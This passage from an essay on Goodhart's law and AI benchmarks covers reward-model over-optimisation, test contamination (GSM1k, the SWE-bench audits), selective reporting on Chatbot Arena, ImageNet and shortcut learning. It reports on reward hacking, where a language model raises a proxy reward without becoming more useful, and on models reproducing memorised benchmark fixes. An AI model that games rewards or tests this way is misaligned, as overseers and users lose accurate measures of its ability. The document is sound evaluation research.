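| 5 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 0.2 |

A score of 3 is almost as informative as before, because capable systems reach it much more often than wildly mismeasured ones do. Hardly any system reaches 6 without a large measurement error, so a system that scores 6 has almost certainly been mismeasured, and its capacity is probably near average. Choosing the highest scorer was safe in the regressional case, but here it would mean choosing a worse system than one that scored 3.

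This mixture resembles a heavy tail only over the range in the table, but the principle is general. By the same principle, if capacity is heavy-tailed and the errors are not, extreme scores come mostly from capacity. A metric capped at 100 percent also limits how far an error can raise a score.

### Over-optimised reward models

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton examined what happens when developers take this training too far.

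Paying people to judge every answer would have been expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, instead. They used it to pick the better answer from each pair and trained smaller proxy models on those choices. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers were improving. One method was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself so that it produces higher-scoring answers.

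As they optimised harder, the proxy score went on rising, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gold scores:

- for best-of-n sampling, R(d) = d(α − βd)
- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the improvement in the gold score, and d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the optimisation has moved the answers from those of the original model. The coefficient α determines how fast the answers improve at first, and β determines how fast over-optimisation cancels the improvement.

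With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the improvement in the best-of-n formula peaks at 1 when d is 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. It falls back to zero when d is 4, or about 24 million answers, and beyond that the chosen answers are worse than the original model's. The regressional formula cannot produce this decline, because in it a higher score always means a higher expected capacity.

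Larger proxy models and more training data let the gold score rise further before it fell. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point worked much like stopping early.

The experiment used small models by today's standards, and its gold model was only a substitute for people. Later studies have extended it. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues removed most of the decline in a similar experiment by using several reward models and giving weight to the most pessimistic. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), found that combining reward models reduced the problem without eliminating it, because the models shared some of their errors. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall with methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

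*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a language model can obtain an arbitrarily high reward without becoming any more useful than the model it started from, even with a penalty for moving away from that model. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have light-tailed errors, so the theorem describes a possible danger more than an observed one.

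### Proxy failure and the treadmill

John, Caldwell and colleagues argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, 2023) that a single process underlies all such cases. They call it proxy failure, and use the term for any divergence between proxy and goal, even a partial one. Their first example is from Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid a reward for dead rats and later, when the heaps of bodies became a nuisance, for tails alone. People soon saw live rats without tails, and some residents began breeding rats for the reward. When the officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged.

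In their account, a regulator has a goal and uses a proxy to reward or select agents. Regulators and agents don't have to be people or be aware of what they are doing. For example, peahens are regulators when they choose peacocks by their tails. For an AI benchmark, the regulators include the investors, customers and research managers who favour systems with high scores, and the agents include the companies and the models they train. Regulators rely on proxies because they cannot observe an abstract goal directly or foresee every consequence of an action, and because they need a single scale on which to rank their options.

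John and colleagues propose that pressure towards failure arises under two conditions. The proxy must have consequences for the agents, and the system must be complex enough that some actions raise the proxy without serving the goal. Teaching a model general mathematical methods may raise both its score and its ability. Making it better at noticing a user's confusion may improve its ability without affecting its score, while training it on the test's answers may raise its score without improving its ability. People who reward scores hope to encourage work that improves both, but they also encourage training on the answers, which often takes less effort.

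They also expect failure to be more likely in more complex systems, partly because such systems may produce heavier tails. They acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested this and that they don't know what a formal model of their general mechanism would look like. Their article therefore helps to identify cases of failure and their causes but, unlike the formulas of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, can't predict how large a failure will be.

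In a "proxy treadmill", agents find an easier way to produce a proxy, regulators respond to the failing proxy by demanding more of it or adding requirements, and the agents learn to meet those too. McCoy and Haig described the process in 2020 with an example from pregnancy. The mother's body once used a hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos evolved a hormone that mimics it, and after several rounds of this process they now produce enormous amounts, which mothers have come to require.

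Proxy failure leads to instability, escalation and elaboration. AI benchmarks show all three, since scores soon reach the ceiling, the questions get harder, and researchers add new kinds of test. FrontierMath gained Tier 4 and then a set of unsolved problems within two years. But test makers would also have to keep replacing their tests if they were measuring a real ability that was growing quickly, much as a school gives older children harder exams. So a succession of harder tests is only weak evidence of proxy failure.

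An organisation may find it hard to stop competing on a proxy while its rivals continue. Princeton University tried to stop grade inflation on its own, but other universities did not follow and students began to rank Princeton lower, so it eventually gave up. An AI company that refused to publish benchmark scores might be at a similar disadvantage.

### When pushing on a proxy is harmless

Pressure on a proxy does not always make it fail. People have no reason to inflate a score if they gain nothing from it, although choosing the best of several scores will still favour lucky ones. A proxy also remains good if the only practical ways to raise it also improve the capacity it measures. Biologists use the term "index signal" for a signal of this kind, which an animal cannot fake. A steady supply of new and varied problems may come close to this for mathematics, because it is hard to prepare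 for them without learning the subject.

Score inflation does little harm when it affects every system equally and people only want a ranking, as in the example where all the developers trained equally hard. To measure absolute levels, someone has to estimate the inflation and subtract it. In either case, the errors should not be heavy-tailed, and the scores should stay within a range where someone has checked that they still correlate with the capacity.

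John and colleagues add that regulators take more care if they suffer from their own bad proxies. A firm that rewards sales staff for the number of telephone calls they make may get many short calls and few sales, and then has to correct the scheme or lose money. Customers who buy an AI system because of its scores are under similar pressure, provided they can tell whether it does useful work. In a published commentary on the article, the psychologist Bruce Burns points out that goals also matter. If the residents of Hanoi had wanted fewer rats as much as the officials did, counting tails might have worked reasonably well.

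In their 2026 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco are more pessimistic. They hold that every metric decays under enough optimisation pressure and that AI makes this worse, because a model can adapt to a test without anyone instructing it to. They want the bodies that oversee AI to examine their own tests continually, and propose three principles. Under "reflexive oversight", overseers regularly ask whether they are still measuring the right thing. Under "metrics pluralism", they report several measures that check one another, without combining them into one score. Under the third principle, overseers study how each metric decays rather than only replacing it.

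Every major evaluation would have an expiry date, and could continue after it only if someone showed that it still worked. Evaluators with different incentives would review it for sudden saturation, shrinking differences between the best systems, test material in training data, and benchmark gains that do not appear in real use.

An expiry date is sensible even if decay is common but not inevitable, because nobody knows beforehand which tests will last. Some warning signs are ambiguous, however, since scores also crowd together near the top when models have mastered a task, as Akhtar and colleagues noted. A gap between benchmark gains and real use is better evidence, but detecting it requires good information about systems after their release. The essay cites a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that methods for collecting such information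 are still underdeveloped.

### Two different faults

In their reply to commentators, John and colleagues call it "open" proxy failure when a test never measured the capacity, and "closed" proxy failure when the test measured it until people optimised for it. Their original definition covered only the closed kind, but they separated the two because so many commentators had used "proxy failure" for both.

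The essay in Issues in Science and Technology contains an example of each, although it presents them as parallel. Volkswagen's engineers exploited an emissions test, which is closed failure. The Hubble Space Telescope was launched in 1990 with a mirror of slightly the wrong shape, because the instruments used to check the mirror were badly calibrated. This is open failure, since nobody had manipulated the instruments and they would have been just as wrong if nobody had relied on them.

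The Winograd schema challenge had both faults. Programs could solve some of its sentences by word association from the start, and training on similar problems later weakened whatever connection the test had with common sense. Chess had an open fault, though only as a test of machines.

Landgrebe and Smith attribute a range of benchmark failures to Goodhart's law without separating two different faults. One of their examples is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. OpenAI audited 138 of its problems that a strong model had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Some of the automatic checks rejected correct solutions, which made scores too low. The audit also found that models could reproduce some reference solutions from memory, which made scores too high. Goodhart's law is relevant only to the second finding. Landgrebe and Smith also believe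 that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, but they base this on separate arguments about complex systems. When a benchmark is spoiled, a high score is no longer a reason to believe that a system has a capacity, but this doesn't show that the system lacks it.

A test that measured a capacity until people optimised for it needs a different remedy from one that never measured it. In the first case, new questions of the same kind should expose the problem and may fix the test. In the second, a system that scores well without the capacity will probably do equally well on new questions, so researchers need a different kind of task.

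Whether a failure counts as open or closed depends on what one takes the goal to be. Higgins and colleagues commented that psychologists often accept tests without enough evidence of construct validity, and suggested that researchers neglect hard questions about what a test means in favour of statistics that are easy to report. John and colleagues classify this as open failure if the goal is to understand the mind, because the trouble comes mainly from how hard the mind is to observe. If the goal is to publish valid findings, they classify it as closed, because competition for publication rewards the simple statistics.

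### Whether the theory fits intelligence

All the calculations so far assumed that capacity has a true value. In the regression example it had a mean and a variance, and in the reward model experiment the gold model scored every answer. Intelligence has no agreed scale, so nobody can put its variance into the formula.

Suppose two people look at the same score of 3 on a test whose scores have a variance of 1.25. The first uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to answer hard questions with known answers. Under that definition, capacity accounts for 1 of the variance and error for 0.25, so the first person expects a capacity of 2.4. The second means the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks from little experience, and counts most of what a system has memorised about exam subjects as error. Capacity then accounts for only 0.25 of the variance and error for 1, so the second person expects a capacity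 of 0.6. Both have used the formula correctly, and more questions from the same benchmark would not settle their disagreement.

Manheim writes that Goodhart and Campbell both assumed a coherent goal that people understand. He points to education, where people want schools to prepare students for work, make them curious, produce informed citizens and contribute to a satisfying life. These aims can conflict, and when they do there may be no metric that rises with all of them. He recommends discussion and compromise to make the goal clearer, and thinks an incoherent metric is often worse than none.

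*Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) argues that people should name a goal even when it is hard to define. Goodhart's law describes a measure departing from a goal, so someone who refuses to name the goal cannot see the danger. Braganza also suggests that people can partly define a goal by saying where the proxy goes wrong. For instance, studies that nobody can replicate still count as publications, but they hamper scientific progress. People can make some judgements of this kind about intelligence too. Few would accept a test score as a sign of intelligence, however they define the word, if the system had looked up the answers.

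In *On abstract goals' perverse effects on proxies*, a commentary on the article by John and colleagues, the social psychologist José-Miguel Fernández-Dols (2024) rejects the idea that proxies for abstract goals can succeed or fail. He accepts that a proxy can fail when people can check the goal, such as whether a person has died. But he thinks that goals such as justice or liberty have too many meanings for any single measure to capture, so what people call a proxy's success is only a society's willingness to maintain an "illusion of accomplishment". He argues that counting dead rats in Hanoi was not a faulty measure, because the real goal was to build an ideal France in Vietnam, which was impossible. He also points to religious rites, which churches have kept for many centuries even though they don't make people saintly.

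If he is right, it makes no sense to say that benchmark scores have exceeded intelligence, or that they have not. John and colleagues agree that proxies often serve to make a system look legitimate, and call this a profound insight. But they think he goes too far in blaming the goals, because a proxy can approximate an ideal that nobody will fully reach. In their view, the task is to find where a proxy provides only an illusion and improve it there.

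Their reply is convincing where the different meanings of a goal agree. People who disagree about justice can still agree that a court that sells its verdicts is unjust, even if it decides a record number of cases. Likewise, people with different ideas of intelligence can agree that a leaked answer key has made a score worthless. Such comparisons do not need a single scale. But the reply does not help where the meanings diverge, as they did for the two people with the score of 3. Fernández-Dols is right that nobody can call the proxy a success or a failure in such cases without first choosing a meaning. Even then, the answer may depend on the purpose. In another commentary, *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, Pernu (2024) makes the related point that whether a proxy fails depends on how broadly one looks at the system. A score that rises without any gain in ability has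 failed as a measure of ability, but may still succeed in attracting investment.

His idea that illusions keep proxies in use fits individual benchmarks less well than it fits churches. Researchers often replace a benchmark after only a few years, and in 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after its own audit found faults in the benchmark. But researchers usually replace a benchmark because it no longer distinguishes the best models from one another, and they would do that even if it had never measured intelligence.

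## How models, and the reporting of their scores, are fitted to the test

Developers can fit a language model to a benchmark at every stage of their work, from collecting the training text to deciding which result to publish. Some do this by cheating, some by accident, and some much as a good teacher prepares students for an exam. Depending on the method, this can inflate a score by a few points or change which model ranks first.

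### Test questions in the training data

GSM8k is the benchmark of grade-school word problems on which OpenAI's model once scored 55 percent. OpenAI released it in 2021, so anyone who has gathered web pages to train a model since then has probably gathered some of its problems too. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this mattered by comparing models' scores on GSM8k with their scores on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote without help from any language model.

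A lower score on GSM1k would prove little if its problems were harder than GSM8k's, so the team tried to match the two sets. The writers saw three GSM8k problems and had to produce new ones that needed the same number of steps. Because models make more mistakes with large numbers, the team then discarded problems until the answers in the two sets were of similar size. People who tried to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8k problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems, so the new set was if anything slightly easier.

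The models with the largest drops scored 8 percent lower on the new problems than on GSM8k. Nearly every Phi and Mistral model did worse on the new problems, whatever its size. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8k problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorised the test. The relation was only moderate (squared rank correlation of 0.36).

The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, did about equally well on both sets. Their developers may have removed the test problems from the training data more carefully, or the models may have been good enough at arithmetic that seeing the problems beforehand made no difference. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.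 Even the models with inflated scores could do some arithmetic. Phi-2's score fell by 6 percent, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

These results are from 2024 and cover easy problems. Leaked answers should help more when a problem is hard to solve without them, and software bugs can be very hard to fix. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from public Python projects. The model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the repair, and has to write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. The original fixes are on the web, along with years of discussion about them.

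*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit that led OpenAI to abandon this benchmark. OpenAI began the audit partly because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included the point that the setting had probably been added in a later version of the software, which could have come from the release notes.

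OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from three companies about each task, over as many as 15 turns, to find out what they had memorized. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task and its fix when given only the task's ID number. GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them, so OpenAI used another model to check that it had not.

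Faulty tests had also pushed scores down. The audit found serious flaws in 82 tasks, about 16 percent of the benchmark. If all 82 were impossible to pass honestly, a perfect programmer would score 84 percent. The best models had reached 80.9 percent, after gaining only six points in six months. This close to that ceiling, remembering a few fixes could raise a model's score more than programming better would. But OpenAI did not estimate how many points models gained from memory, so nobody can subtract them from the published scores.

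OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found much less evidence of memorised fixes. In July 2026 it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Software engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken, and a review done mainly by AI agents found 200.

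For some of the broken tasks, making up 9.4 percent of the benchmark, the engineers' main complaint was that an incomplete fix could pass. The other broken tasks, about 25 percent of the benchmark, had faults that should make passing harder, such as requirements that the instructions never mentioned. If those tasks were impossible, no model could score above about 75 percent, but the best score was 80.3 percent. Models must therefore have passed some of them, either by remembering the original code or by guessing what the tests checked for, as a programmer familiar with the project's conventions might also do.

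### Training on the same kind of task

A developer can remove every test question from the training data and still prepare a model for the test. The developer might add exam-style questions and answers to the training text, or try several mixtures of text and keep the one that raises benchmark scores most. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task" and do not regard it as malpractice.

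Developers can also select training data systematically to match a benchmark. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. Comparing every document with every example would take too long, so the study uses a small program trained to predict which documents belong in the top 10 percent. The language model then trains on those documents, which need not contain any test questions.

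Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues wanted to know how much of the apparent progress in language models came from preparation of this kind. They tested 56 models on GSM8k and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. To compare older and newer models fairly, they fitted this formula to the scores:

score = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the score from guessing and C is the amount of computation used to train the model. The model only guesses until C reaches the threshold c, after which its score rises at a rate α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much higher the newer models score than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. θ was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8k.

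The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, called fine-tuning, and tested it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8k. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little, so the difference between them was no longer statistically significant. In another experiment, using only older models, fine-tuning some of them produced a gap much like the original one, and fine-tuning all of them closed it.

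Newer models had no advantage over older ones on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, or on a set of grade-school questions until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's format, with lettered options to choose from. The newer models had probably become better at multiple-choice questions in general, because memorised answers should have helped with the original format too.

Skill at answering multiple-choice questions is a poor reason to call a model more knowledgeable. The mathematics result is harder to interpret, because an older model that catches up after training on 600,000 problems could have gained the same real ability as the newer one. Still, the experiment shows that a higher score need not come from a better way of building models, since a fairly small amount of extra training can produce the same gain. These findings cover only models from before mid-2024 with at most 70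 billion parameters.

### Practice environments

Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks whose results a program can check. This works best in mathematics and programming. Benchmarks need the same kind of automatic checking, so almost any benchmark can also serve as a template for training tasks.

In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, published in December 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described his "general apathy and loss of trust in benchmarks". He wrote that teams at the laboratories inevitably build practice environments close to the benchmarks, so models become good at those kinds of problem. The teams do not need to copy the test questions to do this. Using new questions every month would therefore reveal whether a model had memorised old answers, but not whether it had practised thousands of similar problems.

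Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, had made a similar point a month before in *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He says he has heard that all the companies have teams who produce new training environments. He thinks people who want good results at a model's release take inspiration from the evaluations, perhaps without meaning to. If models are also poor at applying what they learn to other tasks, that could explain why they do so well in tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and later bring back the first.

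Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever expects the second student to have the better career. He thinks that models resemble the first, except that their developers collect every competition problem ever set and then generate more.

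Karpathy and Sutskever both know the industry from the inside, but they offered no measurements. Sutskever also suggested another possible explanation for the gap, that reinforcement learning makes models too narrowly focused whatever tasks they practise on. The best result on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, but it is hard to tell from scores alone whether such a rise comes from better programming, practice on similar repairs, or both.

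Researchers can check training tasks for questions copied from tests. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 training tasks for models that use a computer's command line. The researchers compared each one with 3,251 tasks from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. This kind of check can find a paraphrased test question, but it isn't designed to measure how far practice on new tasks of the same kind will raise a score without improving the model at anything else.

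### Choosing the best version and reporting it

By the end of training, a developer often has several versions of a model, each slightly better at different things, and has to choose one to release. Test scores are a natural way to choose, but choosing by score also favours versions that were lucky on the test, which is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. The effect is large enough to matter on a crowded leaderboard.

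Chatbot Arena, a public website that began in 2023, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into a score that adjusts for the strength of each opponent. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the Arena let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the score of their favourite. Between January and March 2025 they counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, as well as 10 from Google and none from universities.

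To see how much scores could vary by chance, the researchers submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other developers' models in between. They also submitted two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for a simulation of larger numbers of versions, but the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good versions, and each score differs from the truth by a normally distributed random error, whose usual size is the standard error. If Φ(x) is the probability that one score is less than x standard errors above the truth, then the probability that all 27 scores are below that level is Φ(x)²⁷. This equals one half when Φ(x) is about 0.975 and x is about 1.95. The best score therefore has an even chance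 of being more than 1.95 standard errors too high, and on average it is 2.0 standard errors too high.

The Arena's margins of error for the two identical copies were about 21 points. If these are 95 percent margins, as is customary, one standard error is about 11 points. The best of 27 equally good versions would then score about 21 points too high. On the Arena's scale, a model that leads another by 21 points should win about 53 percent of their contests. That difference in quality is tiny, but 21 extra points could move a model up several places.

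Meta's versions presumably differed in quality, so some of the gain from choosing the highest-scoring one would be real. If their quality varied as much as the random errors in their scores, the highest-scoring of the 27 would score about 2.8 standard errors above their average, and half of that lead would reflect higher quality.

Through private testing, a company also collects more of the requests that visitors type and can train on them. Singh and colleagues tested the effect of such training on a small model, raising the share of fine-tuning data that came from the Arena from zero to 70 percent while keeping the total fixed. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of similar requests, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but the model improved little on other tasks. Of all these studies, this one gives the clearest evidence that training can raise one score without a matching gain elsewhere.

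Most of the study's lead researchers worked at Cohere, a company that competes on the Arena and had complained to its organisers that its model appeared too rarely. That is a reason to be careful with their account of how the site treated different companies, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic of choosing the best of 27. The researchers recommend that the Arena publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three.

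A company can also choose the conditions of a test. Zhang and colleagues warn that some of their GSM8k scores may be lower than those the developers published, because they gave every model the same standard instructions rather than looking for the wording that suited each one best. A company can similarly choose the harness, the software that supplies a model with prompts, tools and memory. Even an honest report of the best result can therefore mislead someone who compares it with a rival's result under other conditions.

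### Why ImageNet's ranking survived

The best evidence that a popular benchmark can stay useful despite this fitting comes from ImageNet, the collection of photographs on which neural networks made their breakthrough in 2012. Researchers tested their programs on the same images for almost a decade and used the results to adjust them.

In theory, repeated submissions to the same test could have greatly inflated scores. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions and its organiser announces an exact score for every submission. Someone who knows nothing about the subject could submit many sets of random answers, reverse every answer in the sets that score below 50 percent, and then answer each question by a majority vote over all the sets. The vote would score about 60 percent after 1,000 submissions and about 79 percent after 10,000, although the same person would still score about 50 percent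 on new questions.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test to check whether anything like this had happened. They collected photographs from the same website and roughly the same period as the originals, and had online workers label them using the original instructions. They then tested models from the previous ten years on 10,000 of the new images.

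Every model did worse, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The researchers estimate that the best model lost the equivalent of about five years of progress. Yet the order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line fitted the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The slope of 1.11 means that each one-point gain in accuracy on the old images came with an average gain of 1.11 points on the new ones. The accuracy of AlexNet, the eight-layer network of 2012, fell from 56.5 percent on the old images to 44.0 percent on the new ones. The best model fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent, so its lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 points to 28.2. If researchers had merely been fitting their models to the old images, the later models' lead should have shrunk.

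Random variation could not explain a drop of this size either, since it accounts for only about one point in a test of 10,000 images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest images they had collected, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original test. Although the researchers had tried very hard to repeat the original procedure, a small difference in how people picked the images lowered every model's score by more than ten points.

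Part of the argument depends on how one measures the loss of accuracy. The best model's share of wrong answers rose from 17.1 to 27.8 percent, an increase of nearly two-thirds, while AlexNet's rose by less than a third. By that measure the later model's loss was larger, so some fitting to the old images remains possible. The ranking of the models is the stronger finding because it is the same by either measure.

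The researchers made the new images as similar to the old ones as they could. Salaudeen and Hardt instead made ImageNot, a dataset deliberately different from ImageNet. They trained models on ImageNot from scratch, using six well-known learning methods that had each raised scores on ImageNet. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that the methods brought similar gains on ImageNot. The ranking of models on ImageNet also stays largely the same under different scoring rules, even though about 20 percent of the images could plausibly have more than one label.

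Reuse probably did so little harm because the researchers worked very differently from the person who sends in random answers. The theoretical danger comes from learning something new from every submission and using all of it, as that person does. The researchers trained each program on a separate set of images, so it had to recognise objects in general before it could do well on the test. They used the test results mainly to decide which of a few promising designs to keep. The programs also tended to make the same mistakes, so each new score revealed little about the test images that earlier scores had not.

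Hardt concludes that benchmarks establish rankings, but that the scores themselves deserve much less trust. Quanta Magazine describes him as believing that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be repaired. ImageNet supports his distinction between rankings and scores well. The score of 82.9 percent was more than ten points off as a measure of how often a program recognises objects, even in similar photographs, but the ranking was a sound guide to which kind of neural network to develop further. A ranking is of limited help in deciding whether any of the programs is intelligent, however, because it can be correct even if none of them is.

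### Rankings when developers choose their own training data

ImageNet supplied images for training as well as testing. Since competitors usually trained on the same images, a program that scored higher probably had a better design. Developers of language models each collect their own training data and rarely publish it, so outsiders can't tell whether a model came first because of its design or because its developers prepared it more thoroughly for that kind of test.

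This is why Hardt thinks the lesson of ImageNet holds less well for language models. When he, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave all their models the same fine-tuning, the rankings on MMLU and GSM8k changed significantly, and some model families no longer looked clearly superior. Rankings can also differ between tests of much the same subject. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that models ranked differently on GSM8k than on MathQA, another set of mathematics problems.

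Hardt and his colleagues propose giving every model the same training for the task before testing it. After such training, the rankings on GSM8k and MathQA agreed much better. Rankings that had already agreed, such as those on GSM8k and a varied version of it, still did. The 2026 study used a form of reinforcement learning that needs no separate collection of training examples, which removes one practical obstacle.

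Giving a model extra training before a test takes computing power, and the tester has to be able to train the model, which its owner may not allow. A company may also have trained its model on a large private collection of tasks that no tester can match, in which case a little extra training for every model won't remove its advantage.

Comparing models after equal preparation helps a researcher who wants to know which model learns a task best, or which design to build on. Many readers of a leaderboard are instead choosing a model to use now, and they will get it with whatever preparation its developers gave it. If that preparation suits the work they need done, the model's advantage is real, and a test that removed it would rank the wrong model first for them.

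## Correct answers reached by unintended routes

In 1904 admirers hailed a German horse called Clever Hans as the first thinking animal. People asked him to add numbers, read a clock or recognise a playing card, and he tapped out the answer with his hoof. He could do this even when his trainer, von Osten, was absent, and an official study that year concluded that his abilities were genuine. Since other people could put new questions to him, he can't simply have memorised the answers.

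The psychologist Oskar Pfungst worked out how Hans answered by controlling what the questioners knew. In a procedure quoted in Amusing Planet's *Clever Hans* (2020), von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. Pfungst immediately repeated each test with questioners who knew the answer, so tiredness or stubbornness could not explain the difference in results.

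Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, retells the case in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Hans also failed when he could not see the questioner's face. He had learned to tap until the questioner's expression changed slightly, which happened when he reached the right number. Questioners gave this cue without meaning to, and Pfungst could not stop himself from giving it even when he tried.

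New questions can expose a model that has memorised its answers, but they would not have exposed Clever Hans, who was using a shortcut. A shortcut is a way of getting test items right without using the capacity the test was meant to measure. It works on new items as long as they contain the same clue as the old ones.

### A shortcut in a language test

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for shortcuts in models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by working out who paid whom, or by using a much simpler rule and answering yes whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. The rule fails if the second sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge", which uses the same words as the first but does not follow from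 it.

The models had learned the task from MNLI, a collection of 392,702 sentence pairs. In 2,419 of these pairs, the second sentence used only words from the first. The rule gave the right answer for 2,158 of them, so training put little pressure on the models to learn anything better. The ordinary MNLI test could hardly detect the problem either. If its questions had the same mix as the training pairs, following the rule every time it applied would lower a model's accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

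A model can get many questions right on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, by answering yes whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. McCoy and his colleagues built a test called HANS to distinguish this rule from real understanding. They wrote 30 sentence patterns and generated 1,000 pairs from each. The rule, or a narrower version of it, gave the right answer for half of the patterns and the wrong answer for the other half. Four models that had scored well on MNLI got nearly everything right where the rule worked, but mostly scored below 10 percent where it failed, although guessing would have scored 50 percent. BERT, then one of the best language models, scored zero on pairs in which the second sentence only swapped the two people in the first.

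The uneven scores on the two halves are better evidence of a shortcut than a low overall score would be, because a model that merely found the sentences difficult should have made mistakes on both halves. Online workers got 76 percent right and scored almost the same on each half.

The researchers then retrained the models with 30,000 extra pairs of the same kinds, and most of them did very well on HANS. BERT's score on the original MNLI test rose only from 84.1 to 84.4 percent, even though it had stopped making a whole class of mistakes. But when the researchers left some patterns out of the extra training, BERT got every example of one of them wrong. It had probably learned to answer no for all passive sentences, which would mean it had replaced one shortcut with another.

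### Changing what should not matter

One way to find a shortcut is to change a question without changing how to solve it. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives an example from researchers at Apple. In a math problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 190. The researchers added to the problem that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average, which doesn't change the total. All the models they tested did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this.

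Altering a question can also make it harder for everyone, so it helps to test the altered version on people. Mitchell and Martha Lewis did this with puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" They rewrote the puzzles using a reordered alphabet or symbols in place of letters. People did about as well as before, while GPT-3 and several later GPT models did much worse.

Results from more recent models are mixed. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions about medical images, including 175 that clinicians had agreed nobody could answer without the image. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, GPT-5's score rose from 66.3 to 70.9 percent with the images and fell from 37.7 to 32.0 percent without them, though the fall amounts to only ten questions. Ananya reports that in another study, of 11 models,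 reordering the options could affect scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

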